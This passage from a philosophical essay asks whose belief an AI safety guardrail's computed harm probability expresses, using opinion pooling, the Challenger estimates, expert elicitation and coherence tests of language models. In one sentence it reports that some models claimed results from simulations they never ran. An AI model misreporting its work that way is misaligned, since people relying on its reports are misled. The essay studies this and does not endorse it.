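| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects the certificate that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of opinions. The regulator could vote on the two conditions only and let the conclusion follow, but it would then certify a system that two of its three officials would refuse. List and Pettit would still call this the group's own judgement, even though it can't be inferred from what the members think about the same question.

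A regulator that combines its officials' probabilities can get different results depending on whether it averages their conclusions or their premises. Suppose a blackout happens only when a sensor and a breaker both fail, and the two failures are independent. One official gives each failure a probability of 10%, and so gives the blackout 1%. Another gives each failure 30%, and so gives the blackout 9%. The average of their conclusions is 5%. If the regulator averages their premises instead, each failure gets 20% and the blackout gets 4%.

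List and Pettit's account most readily allows a number that the regulator didn't compute to count as the regulator's credence, since running a developer's software could be part of the official procedure. It also suggests testing whether the regulator really has a credence of 1.6 in 100,000 by checking whether it uses that number in its other decisions, such as setting the operator's insurance or deciding how many generators hospitals must keep. A regulator that uses 1.6 in 100,000 to license the system but 1 in 1,000 to plan for emergencies has no single credence about blackouts.

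### Pooling the developers' probabilities

A regulator that trusts both developers equally might want to combine their two probabilities into one, which statisticians call opinion pooling. Linear pooling takes a weighted average. With equal weights, Developer One's 1.6 in 100,000 and Developer Two's 15.2 in 100,000 average to about 8.4 in 100,000, and the system passes.

But the regulator could also have used the same opinions, data and weights in a different order, averaging the priors first and then updating on the data. The averaged priors are 0.75 for theory A, 0.195 for B and 0.055 for C. Multiplying them by the relative likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.75, 0.0975 and 0.0055, which sum to 0.853. Dividing each by that sum gives the updated probabilities of the theories, and the probability of harm is then about 7.7 in 100,000.

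The results differ because updating an averaged prior also changes each developer's weight. The data had a relative probability of 0.946 under Developer One's prior and 0.76 under Developer Two's. Developer One predicted the data somewhat better, so Bayes' theorem raises that developer's weight from 50% to about 55%, while averaging the posteriors leaves it at 50%.

Geometric pooling multiplies the opinions instead of adding them. For two people with equal weights, the rule is

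pooled probability of a theory = √(first person's probability × second person's probability) ÷ (the sum of these square roots over all the theories)

Pooling the two priors gives 0.789, 0.177 and 0.034. Updating on the data then gives 0.896, 0.100 and 0.004, and a harm probability of about 4.9 in 100,000. Pooling the two posteriors gives exactly the same answer, because multiplying both developers' probabilities for a theory by the same likelihood also multiplies the square root of their product by that likelihood.

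| | Pool the priors, then update | Update, then pool the posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 7.7 in 100,000 | 8.4 in 100,000 |
| Geometric pooling | 4.9 in 100,000 | 4.9 in 100,000 |

Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. If the regulator pools the two harm probabilities directly, without going through the theories, it gets 5.0 in 100,000 instead of 4.9, whereas linear pooling gives the same answer both ways. That discrepancy is small, but geometric pooling also lets any participant veto a theory. Suppose that Developer One had never thought of theory C, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Because geometric pooling multiplies probabilities, C's pooled probability would also be zero, and the harm probability would drop to 1.1 in 100,000, even though Developer Two gave C a prior of 10%. Averaging the posteriors would still have given 7.9 in 100,000. This seems a serious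 fault for a safety regulator, because one developer could eliminate the most dangerous theory just by failing to think of it.

All the pooled results in the table are below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but if the limit were 5 in 100,000, the system would pass under geometric pooling and fail under linear pooling. The result also depends on the weights. If the regulator averages the posteriors and gives Developer Two more than about 62% of the weight, the system fails even the limit of 1 in 10,000.

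This is a problem for the summary account in particular. The developers' beliefs are fixed in this example, but they don't determine whether the summary is 8.4, 7.7 or 4.9 in 100,000. Someone who calls 8.4 in 100,000 "the institution's belief" is describing something the institution partly created by choosing a rule.

A defender of institutional belief can reply that the regulator should fix its procedure in advance. If its rules have for years defined the official probability as the equal-weight geometric pool of two independent analyses, there is only one candidate, and nobody can choose a rule for its result. This is a good reply, and on List and Pettit's account a fixed procedure supplies much of what a group belief needs. Fixing the procedure in advance also gives the regulator a reason to avoid some procedures. A regulator that plans to average posteriors plans to depart from Bayes'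 theorem, because its averaged prior and the data imply 7.7 in 100,000 but it will announce 8.4. This exposes it to the same sure-loss bets as a person who plans to depart from the theorem.

Still, setting a rule doesn't make its output a belief. A rule book could just as firmly prescribe the lower of the two developers' numbers. Its writers might have wanted to treat applicants equally or make audits easy, which are sensible aims but not evidence about blackouts. The case for calling the output a belief is stronger if the regulator also uses it in other decisions and changes the rule when it learns that the results tend to be too low.

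### The Challenger estimates

Many NASA engineers didn't share the agency's official probability of failure. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

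The estimates for failure of the main engines were similarly far apart. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the probability at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, that comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the known problems that nobody had solved.

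Pooling the estimates would hardly have shown what NASA believed. If we take the independent engineer's figure as 1.5 in 100, the average of the four engine estimates is about 1 in 220, and the geometric pool is about 1 in 2,100. These results differ by a factor of nearly ten, compared with less than two for the grid developers, because the people here disagree much more.

On Gilbert's account, 1 in 100,000 could well have been NASA's belief, since management stated it on the agency's behalf. Feynman considered two explanations of why managers gave such a low figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's "perfection and success" to secure funding. Or they may have sincerely believed it, which would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. If the first explanation is right, perhaps nobody at NASA held the official credence. If the second is right,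 some managers held it but the engineers who reported to them did not. A member of the public who read the official figure couldn't have told which explanation was right.

Officials had also defended a low failure probability for the booster rockets by saying that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same question applies to a regulator's number if everyone involved knows which side of the limit it has to fall on.

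The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights, two of which killed their crews. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' rough figure of 1 in 100 fits the record far better.

### Owning a judgement

An official probability can also fail to match anyone's belief even when no one means to mislead. In *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, Rougier and Crucifix (2012) consider scientific advice from the position of a "risk manager", who has to choose a policy and justify the choice to an auditor. They say that scientists who want to help the risk manager must answer the question, own the judgement, and be coherent.

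To answer the question, a scientist must give the total uncertainty. The risk manager can't choose which sources of uncertainty will affect the sea level in 2100, so a probability that holds only "assuming that the simulator is correct" is no use. Rougier and Crucifix compare this to assuming that the American currency is the jam doughnut. If the scientist won't assess the simulator's limitations, the risk manager certainly can't.

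Owning the judgement means giving one's own probability, not someone else's. Rougier and Crucifix say a scientist fails to do this when he or she begins, "according to the recent IPCC report". The scientist has nothing at stake in such a statement, and Rougier and Crucifix think the risk manager should treat it as worthless. They suggest asking people who state a probability whether they would bet at that price, since "the answer could be very revealing".

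Coherence means following the rules of probability, which people easily break without noticing. But Rougier and Crucifix warn against being too impressed by an assessment taken directly from a full Bayesian calculation, because they would expect it to be simplistic. The calculation is done in a simplified "small world", while the risk manager has to act in the real one. Its result should inform the manager's probability but need not be the same as it.

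Rougier and Crucifix regard the IPCC's reports as valuable sources of information, but write that "no one owns the judgements in them", partly because the IPCC's process is sociologically and politically complex. A sensible risk manager would therefore consult a climate scientist who has read the reports and knows how the panel works. But a large climate simulator is the work of many people, and a single scientist can't own it or easily judge how much uncertainty its limitations create. Scientists can own a small model that they have written and checked themselves. To help them judge the large ones, Rougier and Crucifix want research centres to run a simulator under many different settings. They calculate that even a modest experiment would need about 120,000 simulated years, which would have taken one centre a century at 2012 computing speeds.

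Gilbert could answer that the IPCC's authors own the judgements jointly because they have agreed to publish them as a body. This would fit a proposal by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, which Harris (2021) explains in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*. Winsberg would have the IPCC use likelihood terms such as "likely" for the range of credences that its authors accept as rational given the evidence. His proposal is for future reports, though. Harris argues that no valid interpretation of the existing terms fits the IPCC's own instructions to authors, and Corey Dethier reads the terms as scores for how well the evidence fits a hypothesis, which need not be anyone's credence.

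Rougier and Crucifix also complain that the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty never defines "probability". They write that policymakers need to know whether ten climate scientists mean ten different things by it. This seems a strong objection to joint ownership. Authors can agree on the words "probability above 0.66" without sharing a degree of belief, if one of them means a credence and another means the share of simulations that gave a certain result.

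An institution can still acquire a probability from outside. Rougier and Crucifix describe a risk manager's expert as someone whose judgements the manager accepts as her own. A regulator could treat Developer One's analysts as its experts if it could justify the choice to an auditor, which would be awkward because Developer One wants the licence. The software would be harder to treat as an expert because it has nothing at stake in its answers. Rougier and Crucifix would probably treat its output as they treat an IPCC report, as useful information for a person who then forms a judgement.

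### The rule for earthquake hazard

American nuclear regulators have faced a problem very like that of the two developers. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each published a large study of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States. Both relied heavily on expert judgement, and their average hazards for most sites differed significantly. A committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), then worked out how such studies should use experts. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributes differences between studies mainly to procedure.

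Budnitz and colleagues want the final probability distribution to represent the views that "the larger informed technical community" would hold if it carried out the study itself. "Informed" means that everyone in the community had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the study's experts. No such community exists, and a later U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission glossary calls it "a hypothetical construct". The distribution is therefore an estimate of what many specialists would think under conditions that never occur.

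For the most contentious questions, a panel of experts works with an integrator, who may be one person or a small team. Each expert first evaluates the competing models for themselves, then estimates how opinion in the informed community would be spread. Budnitz and colleagues hope the experts will agree that a particular distribution represents the community. They don't expect agreement on the right model, or even on the same probabilities, which would be much harder to get. At their trial workshops, experts who disagreed about which single model of ground motion to use gave very similar weights to the whole range of models.

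If the experts can't agree on a distribution, the integrator has to combine their estimates, and Budnitz and colleagues warn against averaging them automatically. Equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible, depend on one another's data and models to the same degree, and fairly represent the wider community. Otherwise one extreme estimate can dominate. For example, if nine experts put the grid system's risk at 1.6 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 1,000, which is about sixty times the nine experts' estimate and a tenth of the other expert's. Budnitz and colleagues found that studies had produced averages that no one, not even the outlying expert, thought represented the community.

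They also consider it "absolutely necessary" to define who owns the inputs and hence the results. An analyst may not collect and combine opinions without taking responsibility for the outcome. The sponsor owns the study as property, and the project leader takes intellectual responsibility for its technical validity. The integrator is responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the combined distribution and for the process that led to it. When there is a panel, its experts share that responsibility. An integrator could own a result in this sense without believing it, by taking full responsibility for an estimate of what the community would think while personally disagreeing with that view.

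The revised procedure brings responsibility and belief closer together. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the team should now represent the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations" rather than a hypothetical community. Its leader must make sure that the members, "collectively and individually", take full intellectual ownership of the final model. They may not give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to look inclusive. The guidelines state that no quantitative test can prove that a team has represented the range correctly. Independent reviewers follow the work and confirm that the team considered the evidence properly and kept to the procedure. Formal expert judgement is also used beyond earthquakes, and Xing and Morrow (2024) give the Commission newer advice in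 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*.

The operator of a nuclear plant typically sponsors such a study and bases a licence application on it. So even where regulators have thought most carefully about who owns the probability, a small team of scientists must take responsibility for it, and the regulator can rely on it without having a credence of its own.

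An AI regulator could adopt the same rule and accept a harm probability only if an identified team was willing to take responsibility for it. Lorenz and Fritz's automated panels, in which language models play both the experts and the mediator, would not meet this requirement unless people took responsibility for the result. A team could meet it for the three theories in the running example, because its members could discuss theory C for a week and defend the weight they gave it. With millions of machine-written theories, they could defend only the method that produced the weights.

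## Is it the belief of the machine, or of an ideal reasoner?

Software can weigh millions of theories one at a time, which no team of scientists can do. If nobody at the developer or the regulator has a credence that matches the harm probability, perhaps the machine that calculated it does. Or the credence might belong to the ideal reasoner that the machine only approximates.

### What would count as a machine's belief

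Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects. A state is a belief that it is raining if signs of rain tend to cause it and if, together with a wish to stay dry, it tends to make someone pick up an umbrella. On this view a computer could have beliefs, since it doesn't matter what the state is made of.

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, start with an observer trying to make sense of a creature's behaviour. Roughly, the creature has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation gives it. The observer has to assume that the creature is right about most ordinary things, because otherwise almost any behaviour would fit almost any beliefs.

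In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) draw a similar distinction for credences. Mentalists think credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour, while behaviourists think they are numbers an observer derives from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a language model's confidence usually mean it literally, in the mentalist sense. They find it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Some of the evidence comes from probes, small programs trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, but they could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth, and an internal marker for true and false needn't come in degrees, as credences do.

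They also doubt that current methods could measure a model's credences if it had any. One method is to ask the model a question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on the "temperature", a user-chosen setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. Another is to take the probability the model gives to the word "True", but this is a probability about the next word and not obviously about the world. LawZero's Predictor would largely avoid these difficulties, because its designers intend it to output a probability for a statement about the world. That would make the number easier to interpret, but it wouldn't show that the number is a belief.

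*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, and stay the same when someone rewords the question. It should be uniform, so that the same internal marker stands for truth whether the subject is cities or plants. And the model has to use it to produce its output.

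All four are matters of degree, and none is enough by itself. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that were very accurate on simple facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were apparently detecting a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

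### A number on a screen and a number that blocks an action

A program that prints "1.6 in 100,000" and stops would probably not meet the condition about use, because nothing else it does depends on the number. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a less demanding definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a language model believes something if it consistently outputs it when asked directly. Applied to everything, that definition would be broad enough to count a spreadsheet as believing its totals.

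A safety filter is a more interesting case because it blocks an action when the computed probability of harm exceeds a limit, somewhat as a bettor refuses a ticket that costs too much. Suppose that blocking an action costs the grid operator £1,000 and the harm would cost £10 million. If the probability of harm is *p*, allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × £10 million, so blocking is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. A filter with that limit behaves like someone who weighs these costs and treats the computed probability as their credence, and an interpretationist could reasonably describe it that way.

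The filter's behaviour fits other credences equally well. If we multiplied all its harm probabilities by ten and raised the limit to 1 in 1,000, it would block the same actions. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent has consistent preferences among a rich enough set of options, only one set of credences fits those preferences. A filter that can only block or release has far too few options for this. We could find out more by moving the limit and watching when the filter switched between blocking and releasing, as we might vary the price of a betting ticket to measure a person's credence. But we would be setting the limit, and the filter would have nothing to gain or lose.

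The Scientist AI design deliberately separates the probability estimate from the stakes. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in what happens after it makes a prediction. The threshold is part of the surrounding software. If anything here has a credence in the functionalist's sense, it is probably the whole system, since the Predictor turns evidence into a probability and the surrounding software acts on it. The case for attributing a credence to the system would be stronger if the same estimate also determined which substations to repair first and how much reserve power to buy, because a person's belief about blackouts would affect all of these decisions.

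### Tests of coherence

Researchers can test whether a machine's probabilities are coherent without first deciding whether they are beliefs. Most tests so far have used general-purpose language models that were not trained specifically for coherence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) examines how models respond to evidence. In one example, a short text leads up to the name of the speaker's favourite author, and the model gives probabilities to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". The researchers then added that the speaker likes social observers and measured how the odds changed. They also measured the probability the model gave to that remark given each author, which determines how far the odds should change under Bayes' theorem.

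They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The correlation between the required and actual changes was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the larger models in two newer families. But every model changed its odds too little. Even one with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed them only about half as much as its own likelihoods required. These models were trained only to continue text and had not received the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

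Newer models can do much better with a reasoning mode. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that no model could already know the answers. They gave each model the prior, the experimental results and everything it needed to calculate the likelihoods. The models' posteriors were far from correct without a reasoning mode, but those of the newer models were nearly exact when they used one.

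In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula, and models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. The researchers had supplied the prior, so this shows that a machine can work out what follows from someone else's credences, as the program at BT did for the software testers.

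Filbry and colleagues also asked the models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting a rating above various levels. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases. With all the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4, a smaller model, in one case out of 30. It is hard to say what "the model" believes about the film if its answers are consistent only when it can see the earlier ones.

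Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also used separate conversations in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models about the next day's share prices and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the range next to it and 0.8167 to the two together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Suppose a trader buys a bet paying a third of a pound on each separate range and sells one paying the same amount on the combined range. At the model's own prices, the trader gains about 1.1p whatever happens.

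The average guaranteed profit per pound staked ranged from about 0.2p for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20p for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the question could make a model's answers ten times less coherent. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) designed a test with the Scientist AI in mind. The Predictor is supposed to be able to answer a question either directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and the two answers should agree. In one example, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given the sources' track records, the probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The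 overall probability of closure should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation.

On average, the direct and calculated answers differed by about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some other models did noticeably worse. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, part of the disagreement persisted no matter how Potash worded the question, so asking again and averaging wouldn't remove it. Longer reasoning didn't help either.

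Whether such errors would matter for the grid system depends on how large they are at very small probabilities. To make a model's probabilities coherent, at least one of them must change by at least the profit that Andrews and Sarkar measured. For their best model, this averages about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 times the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. A filter with errors of that size would be useless. But errors may shrink along with the probabilities. Potash measured disagreement in log-odds, and GPT-6.1 Sol's average of 0.08 would change a very small probability by only about 8%, moving Developer One's 1.6 in 100,000 to about 1.8. We can't tell from either experiment which to expect, because the share-price questions were about ordinary daily movements and Potash kept the correct answers between 10% and 90%.

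These results don't settle whether a machine has beliefs. People's credences are often incoherent too, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fit together perfectly. Coherence also doesn't require belief, since a pocket calculator can do the perfectly coherent calculation for the three theories in the running example. Good test results remove an objection to saying that a machine has credences, but the argument that it does have them must still rest on what it does with the numbers.

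*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that beliefs differ from other mental representations in being defective if they aren't true. The Predictor's designers first judge its output by a different standard, which is whether it matches the exact Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues accept that this posterior can be mistaken because of a bad prior or too little data. So even if the machine has something like a credence, its designers want it to estimate the credence of a reasoner who had done the whole calculation perfectly.

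### What the evidence supports

Bengio and colleagues describe the exact posterior as what "can be reasonably anticipated given all the available information". This resembles the old philosophical idea that a probability can measure how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, whether or not anyone believes it to that degree.

John Maynard Keynes defended a version of it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes thought that premises can logically support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and that the strength of that support determines how confident it is rational to be. He believed that we can perceive some of these relations of support directly and that many of them have no numerical value. Frank Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive them at all. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap tried to do without intuition by constructing formal languages in which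 the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence follows from definitions alone.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson (not the statistician Williamson who worked with Goldstein) revived the idea in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He starts with a probability distribution that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, then conditions it on everything a person knows. The result is the probability on that person's evidence, which may not match the person's credence.

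Timothy Williamson also denied that this probability always equals an ideal reasoner's degree of belief. For example, our evidence makes it very probable that there are no perfectly rational beings, but a perfectly rational being would hardly believe that. For blackouts the difference probably doesn't matter, and imagining an ideal reasoner is a useful way to picture what the evidence supports. If the machine's number were the probability that the evidence supports, it would be independent of anyone's actual opinions, which would be a considerable advantage for a regulator dealing with two developers who disagree.

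### Choosing the rational prior

Both developers have followed the rules of probability, so we can't say which of their numbers an ideal reasoner would accept unless we know which prior is rational, and perhaps more than one is.

Carnap's own work suggests as much. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he described a whole family of methods, which differ in a number called λ. If an event has occurred *m* times in *n* trials, the probability that it will occur next time is

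(*m* + λ/2) ÷ (*n* + λ)

A large λ makes the method slow to learn from experience. Suppose that similar grid systems have run for 100 years in total without a fatal blackout. With λ = 2, the probability of one next year is about 1 in 100. With λ = 0.02, it is 1 in 10,002, just inside the regulator's limit. Carnap regarded the choice of λ as partly a practical decision, so the regulator couldn't decide by logic alone whether to approve the system.

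We might treat the theories equally. In the running example, a prior of one-third for each theory gives a harm probability of 6.6 in 10,000. But fatal blackouts are very rare under both theories A and B, so someone could count them as two versions of the same theory. A prior of a quarter each for A and B and a half for C gives a harm probability of 12 in 10,000.

A rule that favours short descriptions has the same problem, because the length of a description depends on the language. In the usual version of the rule, each extra bit halves a theory's prior. If a change of programming language shortened theory C's description by only four bits relative to the other two, its prior would become 16 times as large relative to theirs, which would be enough to take Developer One's system over the limit.

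Someone who believes in a single rational prior can answer that it may exist even though we have no method for constructing it. I think this is a fair answer to the philosophical question, and Timothy Williamson's account doesn't depend on having such a method. But it doesn't help us identify whose degree of belief the 1.6 in 100,000 expresses, because if we don't know which prior is the rational one, we don't know whether the machine has used it.

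### Missing theories and missing evidence

An ideal reasoner would know that the set of theories might be incomplete. A model is misspecified if its set of theories doesn't contain the true one. Bayes' theorem can't correct this, because it only moves probability between theories already in the set.

Suppose the truth is theory D, which nobody thought of. D predicts the same trial data as theory A, but it also predicts that the AI system is likely to cut off hospitals during a severe heatwave, which the trial didn't include. Under D, the yearly probability of the harm is 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that when the true theory isn't listed, the posterior concentrates, given enough independent observations, on the listed theories whose predictions of the data are closest to the truth. Here that is theory A, so as the machine gets more trial data, its harm probability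 approaches 1 in 1,000,000, although the true figure is 1 in 100.

A careful person could set aside some probability for theories that nobody has thought of. If Developer One set aside 1% and guessed that harm would have a yearly probability of 1 in 100 under such a theory, this alone would add 1 in 10,000 to the probability of harm, which is the regulator's entire limit. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine whether to set aside 1% or 0.1%.

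The machine may also lack evidence that people have. Carnap held that anyone who applies these probabilities must use all the evidence available, and Timothy Williamson's version uses everything the person knows. The machine uses only the data it has. If an engineer at Developer One noticed that the trial took place in an unusually cool summer but nobody recorded this, all the evidence together would support a higher probability than the one the machine computed.

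It isn't clear what it would mean to believe only what the data support. People sometimes describe a posterior as what you should believe if you observed these data and nothing more. Goldstein argues that this contradicts itself, because observing nothing more is itself information that wasn't among the data. For example, if a developer's records contain no reports of near misses, it matters a great deal whether the sensors could have detected one.

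### Errors in the calculation

An ideal reasoner also makes no calculation errors, while a machine with millions of theories has to approximate. A small error in the weights can cause a large error in the harm probability. Developer One's posterior for theory C is 0.001. If the machine instead gave it 0.010 and reduced the posteriors for the other two theories in proportion, the harm probability would rise from 1.6 in 100,000 to about 1.06 in 10,000, and the system would fail.

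This error moves less than one percentage point of probability between theories and would barely show up in the usual measures. Filbry and colleagues compared posteriors using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical and would be about 0.007 here. A machine could therefore have a nearly perfect posterior and still make the wrong decision.

Sampling can cause such an error. Suppose the software draws 100 theories at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and averages the probabilities of harm under them. About 90% of the time, it wouldn't draw theory C and would typically report around 6 in 1,000,000. The other 10%, it would draw C at least once and report more than 1 in 10,000. The ideal reasoner's 1.6 in 100,000 lies between these results, and a single run could come very close to it only by drawing theory B unusually often. A million draws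 would solve the problem in this example, but a realistic model might contain dangerous theories with far smaller weights.

A machine can sometimes detect that an answer is unreliable. In Potash's experiment, the direct answers that disagreed most with the calculated ones had two to five times the error of those that agreed closely, so large disagreement is useful for choosing which answers to check. But which of the two answers was nearer the truth depended on the model. Both could also be wrong in the same way, for instance because the machine had missed theory C each time.

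Bengio and colleagues listed the effect of approximation errors as an open problem in 2024. The main safety theorem in their 2026 paper instead addresses a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They explicitly exclude harms from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So we may have good reason to think a Predictor isn't systematically misleading, but no guarantee that a particular probability of harm it computes is close to what an ideal reasoner would believe.

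### Goldstein's imagined stranger

Some statisticians use automatic priors, which follow from a general rule instead of anyone's opinion about the case, and call the result "objective". Goldstein thinks this replaces the real question with an easier one. After Harry's ten coin flips, we want to know whether to believe that he has extrasensory perception. Statisticians who use an automatic prior seem to ask instead what a stranger newly arrived on this planet would conclude from the same flips. Goldstein adds that nobody knows the answer to the easier question either.

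This objection is uncomfortable for the grid system. The regulator knows how power stations fail, how developers behave before a deadline and what happened with earlier AI systems, but an automatic prior may include none of this. An ideal reasoner with the regulator's evidence would use all of it, so a probability computed from a prior that leaves it out isn't the ideal reasoner's degree of belief either.

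Goldstein allows that automatic priors are sometimes useful. In a new field, we may know as little as the stranger. With a very large experiment, almost any sensible prior leads to the same conclusion, so an automatic one saves a lot of work. In the running example, if five batches of data favoured the theories in the same ratios as the first, Developer One's harm probability would be about 1.3 in 1,000,000 and Developer Two's about 2.5 in 1,000,000. They would still disagree by a factor of two, but both systems would pass easily, so the regulator would have little reason to care whose prior was better.

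For rare harms, though, a large amount of data may contain little relevant evidence. A year without a fatal blackout has a probability of 99% under theory C and almost 100% under theory A. It would take about 230 such years to reduce the odds of C against A by a factor of ten, as a single batch of the trial data did. The trial data shift the odds faster because they include measurements such as voltage readings, but they support a conclusion about deaths only if the theories correctly connect those measurements to deaths.

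In some cases, no amount of data of the same kind would help. Suppose somebody thinks of theory D and gives it 1% of the prior, taken entirely from theory A. As long as no severe heatwave occurs, A and D predict the same observations, so their odds never change. Even after a million more voltage readings, D would contribute at least 1 in 10,000 to the harm probability. If D had a prior of 0.1%, it would eventually contribute about 1 in 100,000 and the system could pass, so the result would depend on the automatic rule that set the prior.

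Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case involving records of harm. One theory predicts when harm will occur, and another predicts when somebody will record it. While the recording system works correctly, the two theories make identical predictions, so the data don't change the prior odds between them. If the system fails and a death goes unreported, the data will favour the wrong theory.

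## Can it be a probability that belongs to nobody?

Suppose that nobody has a credence of 1.6 in 100,000 in a fatal blackout. The developers wouldn't bet at those odds, the regulator has certified only that the applicant followed the procedure, and the machine has no beliefs. A number can still have content when it is nobody's credence, just as a credence that somebody does hold can have very little. For example, an official may sincerely be "90% sure that the grid will be basically fine" but be unable to say what would count as not fine.

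### Tables that nobody reads

The philosopher Karl Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, imagined a computer that prints a long series of logarithm books, perhaps to 50 decimal places. Libraries receive the books but find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge. He compared the books to a wasps' nest, which is still a wasps' nest after the wasps have left, and argued that a thing is a book because somebody could understand it, even if nobody ever does.

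Popper argued that there is "knowledge without a knower", and placed it in a "third world" of theories, problems and arguments, distinct from physical objects and from states of mind. To show why the distinction matters, he imagined two disasters in which people lose all their machines and everything they have learned about using them. Civilisation can recover after much suffering if the libraries survive, but if they are destroyed too, it won't re-emerge for many millennia. Popper added that scientists often don't believe their own conjectures, and act only on a guess about which line of research looks promising.

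LawZero's guardrail would produce figures much like the ones in those books, because no person would read most of them. An auditor could still retrieve one from the records years later, understand it and find a mistake.

But an entry in a table of logarithms is a theorem, and the theorem about the grid system is only that three theories with certain harm probabilities, priors and likelihoods have a weighted average of 1.6 in 100,000. This is true whether or not anyone believes it, but it implies nothing about any actual grid. Popper's third world also contains conjectures, including false ones, so it could contain a claim about blackouts that nobody believes, but we would still need to know what that claim is.

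### A credence on a supposition

Bayesian statisticians often give positive probabilities to theories that they know to be false. Economists and climate scientists, for example, leave out causes and simplify relationships, and wouldn't bet that any theory in the resulting model is exactly true. The philosopher Jan Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, points out that three claims about this practice can't all be correct:

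1. A theory's positive probability is somebody's degree of belief that the theory is true.
2. The theory is one of several that make up a statistical model.
3. The whole model is a strong idealisation, and probably or certainly false.

Adding a "none of the above" theory doesn't help, because an honest modeller would have to give it nearly all the probability and could no longer compare the others. Sprenger therefore gives up the first claim and takes the probability of a theory to be the credence we would have in it if we supposed that one of the theories in the model described the system fully and correctly.

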